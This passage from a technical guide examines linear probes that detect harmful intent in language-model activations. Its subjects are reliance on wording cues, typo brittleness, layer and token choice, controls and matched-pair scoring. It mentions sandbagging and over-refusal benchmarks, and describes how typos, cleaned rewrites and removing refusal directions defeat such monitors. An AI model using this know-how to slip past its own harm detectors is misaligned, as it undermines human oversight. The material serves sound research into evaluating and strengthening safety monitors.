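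*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) uses four tiny film reviews to show the limits of balancing. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once in each class, so no single word predicts the class. But a classifier can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then get "not very good" wrong. One could also balance the pairs, then the triples, and so on. But once every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is equally common in both classes, a classifier can't learn anything from the text.

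The requests about Ana and Ben in the previous section work the same way. A classifier that counts single words or pairs of neighbouring words cannot separate them. But the sequence "Ben. I am Ben" occurs only in a victim's request. Readers need that sequence to identify Ben as the victim, so balancing it across the requests would remove the distinction.

A more realistic target is that no single word predicts the purpose. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, explain how writers miss it. Suppose a writer drafts equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests containing "secretly", but finds the harmless ones odd and throws out a fraction r of them. The share of harmful requests among those that keep the word is then

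1 / (2 − r)

which is two-thirds if r is one half. Collecting more requests from the same writer doesn't change this share.

They also offer a test for such words. If a word appears in n requests and a share p of these are harmful, then

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

With a vocabulary of 2,000 words, some words will look unbalanced by chance, so a word counts as suspicious only if its z exceeds about 4.4. A word that appears in 40 requests, 30 of them harmful, has a z of 3.2 and passes. If it appears in 80 requests, 60 of them harmful, z is 4.5 and it fails, though 75% of the requests are harmful in both cases. A small set of pairs can therefore pass the test even when many of its words reveal which requests are harmful.

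The same analysis supports the use of control edits, such as changing "please" to "delight". Under strong assumptions, edits remove single-word cues if they change the label about half the time, though Gardner and colleagues admit that real editing doesn't meet those assumptions. In one set of edited yes-or-no questions, the edits changed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and most of the cues disappeared. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit reversed the verdict, and the cues were about as strong as before. Matched pairs in which every edit changes the purpose are more like the film reviews.

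### Probes that learned the wording

The best-known evidence that probes rely on wording comes from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL 2026). They first replicated the result that had made probes look promising. They combined a dataset of harmful requests with one of harmless requests and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the last token's activation at the last layer. On held-back requests from the same two datasets, it was more than 98% accurate for every model and dataset combination they tried.

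The probes did worse on datasets they had not seen. With Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted to harmful requests from BeaverTailsEval and ordinary instructions from Alpaca scored 99.5% on those two sources. It caught only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench, though it correctly passed 86.0% of the harmless requests in Dolly. Probes on larger models did no better. Across seven models with 4 to 72 billion weights, the probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

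The next comparison was with naive Bayes, one of the oldest text classifiers. It looks at how often each word or short sequence of words occurs in the two classes and combines this evidence as if the sequences were independent. It was between 84% and 100% accurate on the original datasets, usually above 95%. It did almost as well as the probes without modeling what sentences mean.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the dangerous content of harmful requests with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful requests and an ordinary harmless dataset, then tested them on these "cleaned" requests. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the cleaned requests as harmless.

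GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned requests, which changed their form but not their harmless meaning. Accuracy on the AdvBench versions rose from 24.4% to 82.7% with a small Gemma model, and from 20.6% to 96.0% with Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the typical phrasing of harmful requests. The probes had also learned trigger words, since they wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

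The cleaned requests are the most convincing part of this. The paraphrases are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues paraphrased only harmless requests, so the probes may have classified them as harmless because of GPT-4o's distinctive style. Paraphrasing the harmful originals too would have settled this. If the probes had also classified those paraphrases as harmless, the recovery would have been only another effect of style.

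Accuracy also makes the collapse on new datasets look worse than it is, because it depends on a threshold. If every request in a new dataset scores a little lower, a probe can miss nearly all the harmful ones while still ranking them above the harmless ones. Such a shift doesn't affect AUROC. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested classifiers on 18 datasets, holding out one whole dataset each time. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that AUROC in those tests was 8 to 16 points lower than in ordinary tests. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than a fall from 99% to 29%.

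Better performance on new datasets doesn't prove that a probe has found the right concept, either. David and Fomin added a sentence to the end of each request, telling the model to classify the input as "malicious" or "benign". On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised a probe's average AUROC on held-out datasets by 3.8 points. Telling the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", with no explanation of the letters, raised it by 3.6 points. They don't claim that their probe reads harmfulness.

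### What unmatched training data can't show

It is hard to draw a general lesson from these failures because the datasets differed in more than harm. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions, while the harmful requests came from datasets with quite different subjects and phrasing. Training on this data didn't favor harm over form or vocabulary, so the probes used whatever separated the datasets. The experiment shows what those probes learned, but not what the activations contain or what a probe fitted to matched pairs would find.

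Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for the objection themselves. They asked three of the models directly whether each request was malicious, and the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, even on AdvBench and HarmBench, where the probes had failed. So the models had the information, at least by the time they answered, and the probes missed it. But this test used only the original datasets, which naive Bayes could also separate. The cleaned requests would have been a better test, although Llama 3.1 would probably still classify a request about baking bread as harmless.

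*The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes fall from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words are removed. A probe with no useful cues should score about 0.5, but a score below 0.10 means that it ranked the harmless request above the malicious one in over 90% of comparisons. Removing the words must have left or created other cues that point the wrong way. The paper then trains probes on benign and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary, and in a small pilot these did substantially better on new pairs of the same kind.

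Other properties depend less on the wording, but still depend on it to some extent. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* studied probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Filtering out the text that revealed the behaviour lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

An untrained model is a useful comparison because it can't have learned what harm is. Olmo 3 7B is an open model with saved copies from throughout its training. A difference-in-means direction between harmful BeaverTails prompts and harmless Alpaca prompts already has an AUROC of about 0.9 in the earliest copies, including one near initialisation, when the weights are still almost random. Even random weights turn different words into different vectors, which is apparently enough to separate these datasets. Rewriting the test prompts in a different vocabulary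 lowers the early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8, and they recover gradually during training. If a probe does as well on a randomly initialised copy of a model as on the model itself, its score is not evidence of what the model has learned.

The layer comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests the same thing. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar datasets.

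### Probes against text classifiers on harder prompts

Tsatsos gave probes a better chance by fitting them to XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words by design. He divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping each safe type with its unsafe contrast, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. He evaluated the text classifiers on the same splits. The best one counted sequences of three to five characters, giving less weight to common ones, and had an AUROC of 0.728. A classifier that counted words reached 0.679, and one that used only prompt length reached 0.508.

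Tsatsos then tested the XSTest probes on 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign, and 655 toxic ones, all from *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for over-refusal. *OR-Bench* defines over-refusal as refusing when a safe and plausible answer is possible, for example when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Alarming but benign prompts flagged |
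|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

On XSTest, every probe beat the text classifier in all eight groups. On OR-Bench the lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama 3.1 8B it was small enough to be due to chance. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation and some are probably wrong, but wrong labels would lower the text classifier's score as well. The last column is the share of benign prompts that a filter using the probe's default threshold would block.

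The choice of harmless requests matters as much as the choice of harmful ones. When Tsatsos replaced the alarming but harmless prompts with 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions and kept the same toxic prompts, every probe had an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.998. The same Llama probe had scored 0.669 before the replacement. A high AUROC may therefore only mean that the harmless requests were easy to distinguish from the harmful ones.

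Thresholds didn't transfer between datasets either. A cutoff that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. This supports the suspicion that shifted scores explain part of the collapse Wang and colleagues found.

The lead of 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest is good evidence that the probes use more than the words in their training data. It is weaker evidence that they detect intent, because XSTest's contrasts often differ in topic, as the previous section explained, and because the comparison favours the probe. The text classifier had to learn what words mean from at most 450 prompts, while the probe uses the activations of a model that learned this from an enormous amount of text. If the held-out group is about poison and no training prompt mentions it, the text classifier can't use the word, but the model's activations already relate it to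 killing. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* shows that more training data can help a text classifier, since its classifier for toxicity improved from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000.

A stricter baseline would average pretrained word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. It would capture the similarity between "irritate" and "annoy" but not who is irritating whom. A probe that beats it must be using something about how the words fit together.

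### Typos

The opposite test changes the text and keeps the purpose the same. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) did this with ordinary typing errors. They fitted a linear probe for malicious intent to Llama 3.1 8B, using about 168,000 requests from 29 datasets, and read the activation at the end of the user's message. Then they made about three small changes to each test message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or ending a question with a full stop.

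Misspelling the prompts lowered the probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of benign requests. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.998 to 0.993, so checking it alone would not have revealed the drop. The misspelt prompts mostly kept their meaning. A separate model compared the answers to 594 pairs of clean and misspelt prompts, some with a typo in every second word, and judged that the intent had been understood the same way in 94.6% of pairs.

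Part of the reason is that a typo mainly affects the activations close to it. A typo rotated the activation of the misspelt token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15% of the effect remained ten tokens later. Errors near the end of a message therefore most affect a probe that reads only the last token. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the activation at the end of the message by 26 degrees, compared with a difference of about 35 degrees between two unrelated prompts. David and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost detection by adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, then fitting and reading the probe at the end of that text.

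The two requests in a matched pair should end the same way, down to the punctuation, because an extra full stop in one of them could change the activation more than the difference in purpose does.

### Controls to run

The text classifiers should use the same folds as the probe. A reasonable set would include separate classifiers for words and word pairs, short character sequences, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and averaged word vectors. The probe has to beat the best of them by more than the scores vary from fold to fold. In the study by Tsatsos, prompt length was useless on average but scored anywhere from 0.21 to 0.83 on individual groups, so a single small test set can make almost any feature look predictive.

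Another useful check is to give a classifier only part of the text. Gururangan and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 for pairs of sentences. A classifier given only one sentence of a pair shouldn't be able to predict how the two are related. In the crossed design from the previous section, a classifier given only the question about chilli sauce or balloons should score 0.5. If it doesn't, the topics and purposes aren't properly crossed.

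The choice of held-out data determines which explanations of a probe's results remain possible. Suppose a probe is trained on requests that open with "I want to please my neighbour" or "I want to annoy my neighbour", each followed by one of the first three questions, while the fourth question is held out.

| Openings in the test | AUROC of a classifier that counts words | What else could explain a high probe score |
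|---|---|---|
| "please" against "annoy" | 1.0 | The word "annoy" |
| "delight" against "irritate" | 0.5 | Unpleasant verbs in general |
| "My neighbour wants to annoy me" against "I want to annoy my neighbour" | 0.5 | Sentences about other people's wishes happen to score lower |

Changing only the topic is a weak test, because the word that reveals the intent is still there. If the wording is held out as well, the word counter fails, because "delight" and "irritate" were not in its training data. The averaged word vectors would still pass this second test, and only the third requires the probe to distinguish the user's wish from the neighbour's. The requests about Ana and Ben can then address the remaining explanation.

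Paraphrase tests should cover both the kind and the unkind requests. A tester can have the same model rewrite both under the same instructions, have a person check that each request kept its purpose, and compare the probe's scores before and after. Adding a few typos to both sets is an easy further test. The results should include the detection rate at a fixed threshold as well as the AUROC, because the typo study found a large drop in the detection rate but almost none in the AUROC.

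The last kind of control concerns the probe itself, which may be able to learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. They then calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

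A probe that does well on both the real labels and randomly assigned ones has probably memorised its examples. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer them.

Two papers question this reasoning. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control tasks are too unlike real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

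A more basic limitation for matched pairs is that selectivity can rule out memorising but not surface features, so it doesn't replace the text classifiers. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But if all the harmless requests were questions, a probe that detects question marks would also be highly selective, because question marks don't help it predict random labels.

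The random labels should also preserve the structure of the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations from different positions in a model's reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so one of its controls shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. With matched pairs, one would randomly choose which request in each training pair to call harmful, fit the probe, and test it on held-out pairs with their true labels. The average score over many repetitions should be close to 0.5.

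Fitting a direction to random labels once isn't enough, because that direction can line up with a real difference between the groups by chance. In Olmo 3 7B, 20 harm directions fitted to random labels had an average AUROC of 0.51, but individual results varied widely in the later copies of the model. A probe fitted to the real labels should beat nearly all of a few hundred such repetitions before its score counts as evidence.

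## Choosing the token and layer to read

Even a short request produces hundreds of activations across tokens and layers, and probes that use different activations can give different results for the same request.

Llama and similar models compute each token's activation only from that token and the ones before it. For example, a matched pair might be "How do I fit a GPS tracker to my wife's car, in case someone steals it?" and "How do I fit a GPS tracker to my wife's car, to see who she meets?" The two requests have the same activations up to and including the comma, so a probe that reads a token at or before the comma has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Any other score means that the code is reading the wrong token, which makes the shared opening a useful test for bugs. If the purpose comes first, as in "I want to annoy my neighbour. How do I make a chilli sauce hotter?", the activations at every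 token of the question can encode it.

The last token of the request is the obvious place to start, since the model can draw on the whole request there. A chat model usually receives a few more tokens after it, from a fixed template that marks where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. These template tokens are the same for every request, so they don't themselves distinguish one request from another. But the model computes the first word of its reply at the last template token, so an activation there may reflect the coming answer more than the user's purpose. This fits with steering experiments that located harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the last template token.

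*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) offers some causal evidence for reading near the end. When the experimenters replaced activations with harmless ones, one token at a time, the final group of tokens had the largest effect on whether the output was harmful. But those tokens are also closest to the output, so the effect doesn't show that they represent the user's purpose.

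### Last token, average or maximum

A probe can pool several tokens instead of reading one. For a linear probe, the score of the average activation equals the average of the token scores. But researchers use the name "max pooling" for two different calculations.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, a request had two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the probe's weights were (1, −1). The tokens score 3 and −3, and their average scores 0. One kind of max pooling keeps the higher score, 3. Another kind takes the larger value in each position, which gives (3, 3), an activation that the model never computed for either token and that scores 0.

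Pooling can also hide the difference between matched requests. If 15 of 20 tokens come before the stated purpose, they contribute nothing to the difference between the averages, which shrinks to a quarter of what the last five tokens alone would give. With a maximum, the purpose may make no difference if the shared words produce the highest values. Longer requests also have more chances to produce a high value, so matching the two groups by token count, as *Skin-Deep* (2026) does for harmful and benign prompts, is a sensible precaution.

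Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared these options on three models, using probes for whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. Reading the last token gave AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.983. Using the highest token score instead lowered them by 0.043 to 0.101. Averaging lowered them by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and raised them by a similar amount for sentiment, although the gains could be due to chance. They suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because an opinion is spread over the whole review. The maximum did poorly because they fitted the direction at last tokens and then applied it to every token. They did not test a direction fitted across all tokens.

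Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, found the same order for harmful prompts. They graded their detector by its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, on a scale up to 100. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 86.3 with the last token, 84.1 with the average and 80.6 with the first token. The first-token score should worry anyone who uses this kind of data. A first token can't reflect anything after it, so this detector had at most the first word of each prompt to go on, yet it scored within six points of the best.

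The last token has weaknesses too. When Mohammad and Bayazıt added 50 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts, the F1 score fell from 86.3 to 85.0, and with 200 tokens to 81.5. Schwarz found that the method of combining token activations could change a study's conclusion. When a probe on Qwen 2.5 32B read only the last token, inserting spaces or underscores into requests made it materially worse by a criterion fixed in advance. When the probe used the maximum or average across tokens, the loss was too small to meet that criterion.

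For long conversations, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes further options, such as averaging the scores within a sliding window or learning which tokens to weight most. Matched pairs are rarely long enough to need them.

### Four reading protocols on the same data

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, treats the choice of reading as an experiment in itself. The study covers 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion weights. They are the base, chat and "abliterated" versions of one model from each of four families, Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. An abliterated model is one whose weights someone has edited to remove the refusal direction. The main experiment gives the models raw prompts, without a template, and takes the largest value of each number over all tokens. It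 has three steps:

1. Fit a direction at every layer, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.
2. Choose the layer with the highest AUROC on 50 more requests from each dataset.
3. Test the direction on 670 harmful requests, 300 of them from two new datasets, and 750 harmless ones, including the safe prompts from XSTest.

The fitting starts from the difference in means and adjusts the direction w to maximise

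U(w) = the average of σ(w · (xᵢ − xⱼ)) over all harmful requests i and harmless requests j

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This makes U a smooth version of the AUROC, which an optimiser can improve in small steps.

The mean AUROC over the 12 models was 0.982. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests, the probes detected 79.7% of the harmful ones. The plain difference in means had a similar AUROC, 0.975, but detected only 70.6%. These detection rates are imprecise because 1% of the 750 harmless requests is only seven or eight, so a few odd prompts can move the threshold. For the abliterated Qwen2.5, the 95% interval for the detection rate ran from 45.5% to 84.0%. Removing the refusal direction changed the AUROC by at most 0.007 between the chat and abliterated versions.

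Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from every prompt before any fitting, because a classifier that checks only for final punctuation separates AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99. Without this step, a probe on the last token would be especially likely to pick up the difference, since that token would be a full stop in one dataset and a word in the other.

Removing punctuation doesn't make the two datasets a matched set, so the design can't separate intent from topic or wording, despite the word "intent" in the paper's title. Schwarz fitted two text classifiers to 100 requests from each of the same datasets, also without final punctuation. On held-out AdvBench requests and safe XSTest prompts, the classifiers had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, while Llorente-Saguer's probes averaged 0.998 on the same two sources. The activations add some information, but the text alone gives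 nearly perfect scores. When Schwarz applied a version of the activation readout to matched pairs, its AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860.

Llorente-Saguer then compared four protocols on the four chat models, choosing the best layer for each. The averages were as follows.

| Input | Pooling | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prompt | Maximum | 0.984 | 81.3% |
| Raw prompt | Last token | 0.972 | 69.3% |
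| Chat format | Maximum | 0.990 | – |
| Chat format | Last token | 0.993 | 90.8% |

With last-token reading, the chat format raised detection by more than 21 points, but it also changed which token was read. The last token of a raw prompt is the final word of the request, which differs from prompt to prompt, while the last token of a formatted prompt always belongs to the template. Reading the final word of the request inside the chat format would separate the effect of the format from that of the token position. It is also a good default for matched pairs, because the model runs as it would in normal use.

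### Two directions for one distinction

In the chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared the direction fitted to the maximum with the difference-in-means direction from the last template token, using the same prompts, format and layer. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart on average, while unrelated directions in such a large space would be close to 90 degrees apart. Yet each direction also worked on the other protocol's activations, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

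Two very different directions can both separate the groups if the groups differ in several ways at once. Suppose again that an activation has two numbers. Each averages 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and within each group they vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Either number alone then gives an AUROC of about 0.98, although the two directions are at right angles. We can't tell from the score which number the model uses, if it uses either.

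Llorente-Saguer also removed the last-token direction v from the activations, using

x′ = x − (x · v)v

with v scaled to length 1, and fitted new probes to what remained. For probes that read the last template token, the AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40. For probes that used the maximum, it changed by no more than 0.02. This mostly follows from the angle, since subtracting a direction 73 degrees away shortens an arrow by only about 4%.

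A related test is less convincing. Llorente-Saguer argues that the signal within each protocol is concentrated along one direction, because new probes do badly after that protocol's own direction is removed. Their mean AUROC was 0.598 for the maximum on raw prompts and 0.780 for the last token in chat format. But that direction was the difference between the two groups' averages, so removing it gives both groups the same average in every direction and leaves a linear probe very little with which to tell them apart. The same would happen in the two-number example, even though each number carries the distinction separately.

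If a probe recovered the one feature that the model uses to recognise harmful requests, changing the pooling should return roughly the same direction. Here it returned a very different direction that worked about as well, so at most one of the two can be that feature. A probe finds a direction that separates two groups of requests when they are read in a particular way. The two directions may be views of a single underlying feature, or one may reflect harmfulness and the other refusal. Llorente-Saguer leaves this open. The maximum is also less useful for studying what the model uses, because the resulting list of numbers isn't the activation of any token. The later layers therefore never receive it, and an experimenter can't patch it in at one position.

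Directions also change when developers train a model further. Tsatsos found rotations of up to 35 degrees between base models and their successors, with little loss of AUROC. In Llorente-Saguer's experiments, three of the four model families behaved similarly. The exception was Gemma 3, where the base model's direction detected only 17.5% of harmful requests in the chat version at a 1% false positive rate, while the chat version's own direction detected 75.1%. A direction and its reading position therefore need retesting on every model.

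### Do late layers resolve the purpose?

A common view holds that early layers of a language model deal with words and late layers with meaning and purpose. Mohammad and Bayazıt apply it to harmful requests. At each layer l they fitted a direction vₗ, which is a difference in means adjusted for how much the requests in each class vary. They then measured how closely the last token's activation xₗ points along it:

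pₗ = (xₗ · vₗ) / (|xₗ| |vₗ|)

The result is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, it stayed near 0 for about eight layers and then rose steadily, to 0.4 or more in the late layers. For harmless prompts, it stayed around 0. Mohammad and Bayazıt take the rise as a sign that the model resolves harmful intent gradually, and they built a detector from the shape of the curve. The detector scored 86.3, compared with 84.7 for a version that used only the last layer.

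The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Each point uses a different direction, so a rise means the groups become easier to separate, not that one signal grows. The paper's formal argument assumes that separability never decreases with depth, which is close to what the argument is meant to explain. The detector still reached an F1 score of 77.2 with random directions, so most of its performance doesn't depend on finding a direction for harm.

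Their other results don't favour the late layers either. A detector restricted to the middle third of the layers scored 84.2 on Llama and 84.7 on Mistral, and one restricted to the late third scored 84.9 and 83.8. Deleting the direction where the curve was steepest, typically around layers 14 to 18, cut Llama's refusals of jailbreak prompts from 94.5% to 61.0%, while deleting it at layer 30 left them at 88.0%. This suggests that the middle layers matter more, although the table reports no random direction for comparison and refusing a request is different from representing its purpose.

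The timing is harder still to reconcile with the claim. On average, the harm score first became high at layer 7.4 for jailbreak prompts and at layer 14.2 for direct harmful requests. If late layers were needed to uncover a concealed purpose, the score should become high later for jailbreaks than for direct requests. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the rising curve to jailbreaks revealing their aim gradually. But jailbreaks do this over the course of the text, and the last token can draw on the whole text from the first layer onwards. A detector that recognised the typical phrasing of jailbreaks would be expected to produce an early signal.

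Elsewhere, performance mostly varies little across layers. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four families, the AUROC exceeded 0.92 from early layers onwards. Sadeghi and Becker's probes improved until about three-eighths of the way through the model and then varied by at most 0.04. For truthfulness in Llama, the AUROC was 0.886 at layer 4, 0.960 at layer 14 and 0.937 at layer 28. The exception is Qwen2.5, where Llorente-Saguer's linear scores dropped below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20. A score based on the angle of the activation stayed above 0.95 in those layers, so the linear probe missed information that was present.

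None of these profiles comes from matched pairs, so the claim about purpose remains untested. A researcher could test it with the neighbour requests by plotting two curves over the layers, one for "please" against "annoy" and one for the Ana and Ben sentences, where no single word reveals the purpose. If purpose takes many layers to work out, the second curve should rise later than the first.

### A procedure for choosing

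The layer and position are part of the probe, and the data used to choose them can't also serve as its test.

1. List the candidates in advance. A reasonable grid has the last token of the request, each template token after it, and the average over the question, at ten evenly spaced layers.
2. Divide the pairs into three sets, for fitting, choosing and testing, without splitting any pair.
3. Fit a probe for every combination and score it on the second set, which should use new wording so that the search doesn't favour an early layer where "annoy" is easy to recognise.
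4. Settle ties by a rule fixed beforehand. Schwarz takes the lowest layer.
5. Test the chosen combination once on the third set.
6. Report the scores of the whole grid, with the best text-only baseline next to them.

Choosing a layer using easy data achieves little. In Llorente-Saguer's study, almost every layer of Qwen3.5 separated AdvBench from Alpaca well, and the procedure picked layer 10 of 24 for the base version and layer 22 for the chat version. An experimenter with few pairs may do better fixing the layer in advance. Sadeghi and Becker fixed theirs at about 44% of the model's depth, and in a later sweep the average AUROC at that depth was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model.

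A claim about the whole grid of positions and layers, such as "purpose first appears at layer 12", needs a correction for the number of combinations searched, but a single test on fresh data does not. Suppose a researcher tests five positions at all 32 layers of Llama on 20 pairs, and the activations contain no information about purpose. If the 160 scores were independent, the highest would still average about 0.75. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the researcher could easily mistake it for a real effect.

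The shuffled-label control from the previous section can measure this inflation if each repetition refits the entire grid and records its highest held-out score. A real score counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of those maxima. Here the held-out pairs need shuffled labels too, so that a real difference between the requests can't affect the comparison. Each repetition should use the same swaps at every layer and position, which preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers and positions.

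For a short list of planned comparisons, Holm's method is simpler. Sadeghi and Becker used it for the 18 comparisons in their pooling study. The method ranks the results by p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. At the usual 5% level, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/18, or about 0.0028, the next below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails.

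The best layer for a probe may be a poor one for an intervention. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments with Llama, truthfulness was almost as easy to read at layer 28 (AUROC 0.937) as at layer 10 (0.946). Adding the difference-in-means direction affected the model's answers about a fortieth as much at layer 28 as at layer 10, although Sadeghi and Becker also allowed different side effects at different layers. A researcher who plans to patch or steer should therefore keep several layers from the grid, including some from the middle of the model.

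## Training and scoring a probe on matched pairs

After choosing a token and layer, researchers can fit a linear probe to a few hundred requests in seconds. The harder decisions are which pairs to train on, which to test on, and what to count as success. A probe can score every harmful request above its harmless partner and still be a poor filter, because there may be no single threshold that separates harmful requests from harmless ones across all pairs.

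### Dividing the pairs

As in the data for *HaloGuard 1.0*, the two requests in a pair and all their paraphrases should go into the same fold (part of the data). Otherwise a familiar topic can hurt the probe's accuracy as well as help it. Suppose the surveillance request about a GPS tracker is in the training set and the theft request is in the test set. If trackers appear in the training set only in a harmful request, the probe will tend to give the theft request a high score too, which makes the probe look worse than it is. Splitting a pair also makes its two scores hard to compare, because they come from differently fitted probes.

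When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, he used a procedure that others can copy:

1. Divide the pairs into five folds with a similar mix of request categories, and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the other four folds into three parts, again by pair, and use them to choose the probe's settings, such as how heavily to penalise large weights.
3. Fit the probe with those settings to all the pairs in the four folds. If the activations need rescaling, calculate the scale from these pairs only.
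4. Find the threshold that makes the fewest errors on the same pairs, giving equal weight to missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones.
5. Apply the probe and the threshold, unchanged, to the fold set aside.
6. Repeat for each fold, then add up the errors and calculate the error rates once.

This produces five probes, whose scores may be on different scales. Schwarz therefore converted each score to standard deviations above or below that probe's average training score before combining the folds.

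The held-out fold should not influence any of these choices, because that can inflate the score. Schwarz selected a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, from each model. When he used unmatched data to select the heads, their AUROCs on a collection of matched pairs were between 0.511 and 0.910. The AUROCs rose to between 0.979 and 0.984 when he selected heads using the labels of those same pairs.

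Every fold contains every category, so this procedure tests the probe on new pairs from categories it saw in training. To test it on new topics, one can hold out a whole category, as Tsatsos did with the groups in XSTest, or use a separately written collection. Error bars should come from resampling whole pairs, because the two members of a pair aren't independent.

### Four ways to score a probe

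Each of these measures answers a different question about the same list of scores:

- Pair ranking is the share of pairs in which the harmful request scores above its own partner, with a tie counting as half.
- Pooled AUROC compares every harmful request with every harmless one and ignores who is paired with whom.
- The false-block rate is the share of harmless requests that score above the threshold. It needs to be read next to the detection rate, the share of harmful requests above the threshold.
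- Balanced threshold error is the average of two shares, the harmful requests that the probe misses and the harmless requests that it blocks. Flagging everything, flagging nothing and guessing all give 0.5.

Suppose a probe scores three pairs. The harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 for explosives, 3 and 2 for GPS trackers, and 1 and 0 for noisy neighbours. The harmful request scores higher in every pair, so pair ranking is 1.0. The pooled AUROC compares each harmful request with all three harmless ones, which makes nine comparisons. The harmful request about explosives scores higher in three of them, the one about trackers in two and the one about neighbours in one, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67.

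No single threshold works well for all three pairs:

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 3.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1/2 |
| 2.5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 1.5 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |

The lowest balanced error that any threshold can achieve on these three pairs is one third, and the error is higher on unseen pairs. If we choose the best threshold for any two pairs, both requests in the third fall on the same side of it, so one is misclassified. The balanced error on each held-out pair is therefore one half, which is no better than guessing.

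The scores depend more on the topic than on the purpose. Moving from one topic to the next shifts a score by 2, while changing the purpose shifts it by 1. Comparing a request with its partner cancels the effect of the topic, but a filter receives each request without a partner to compare it with.

Pair ranking is therefore the more sensitive test of whether a probe responds to the difference within pairs. It doesn't show what that difference is, and it might be only a full stop. The false-block rate and the balanced error show whether the probe is usable for making decisions.

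### The Entanglement Wall

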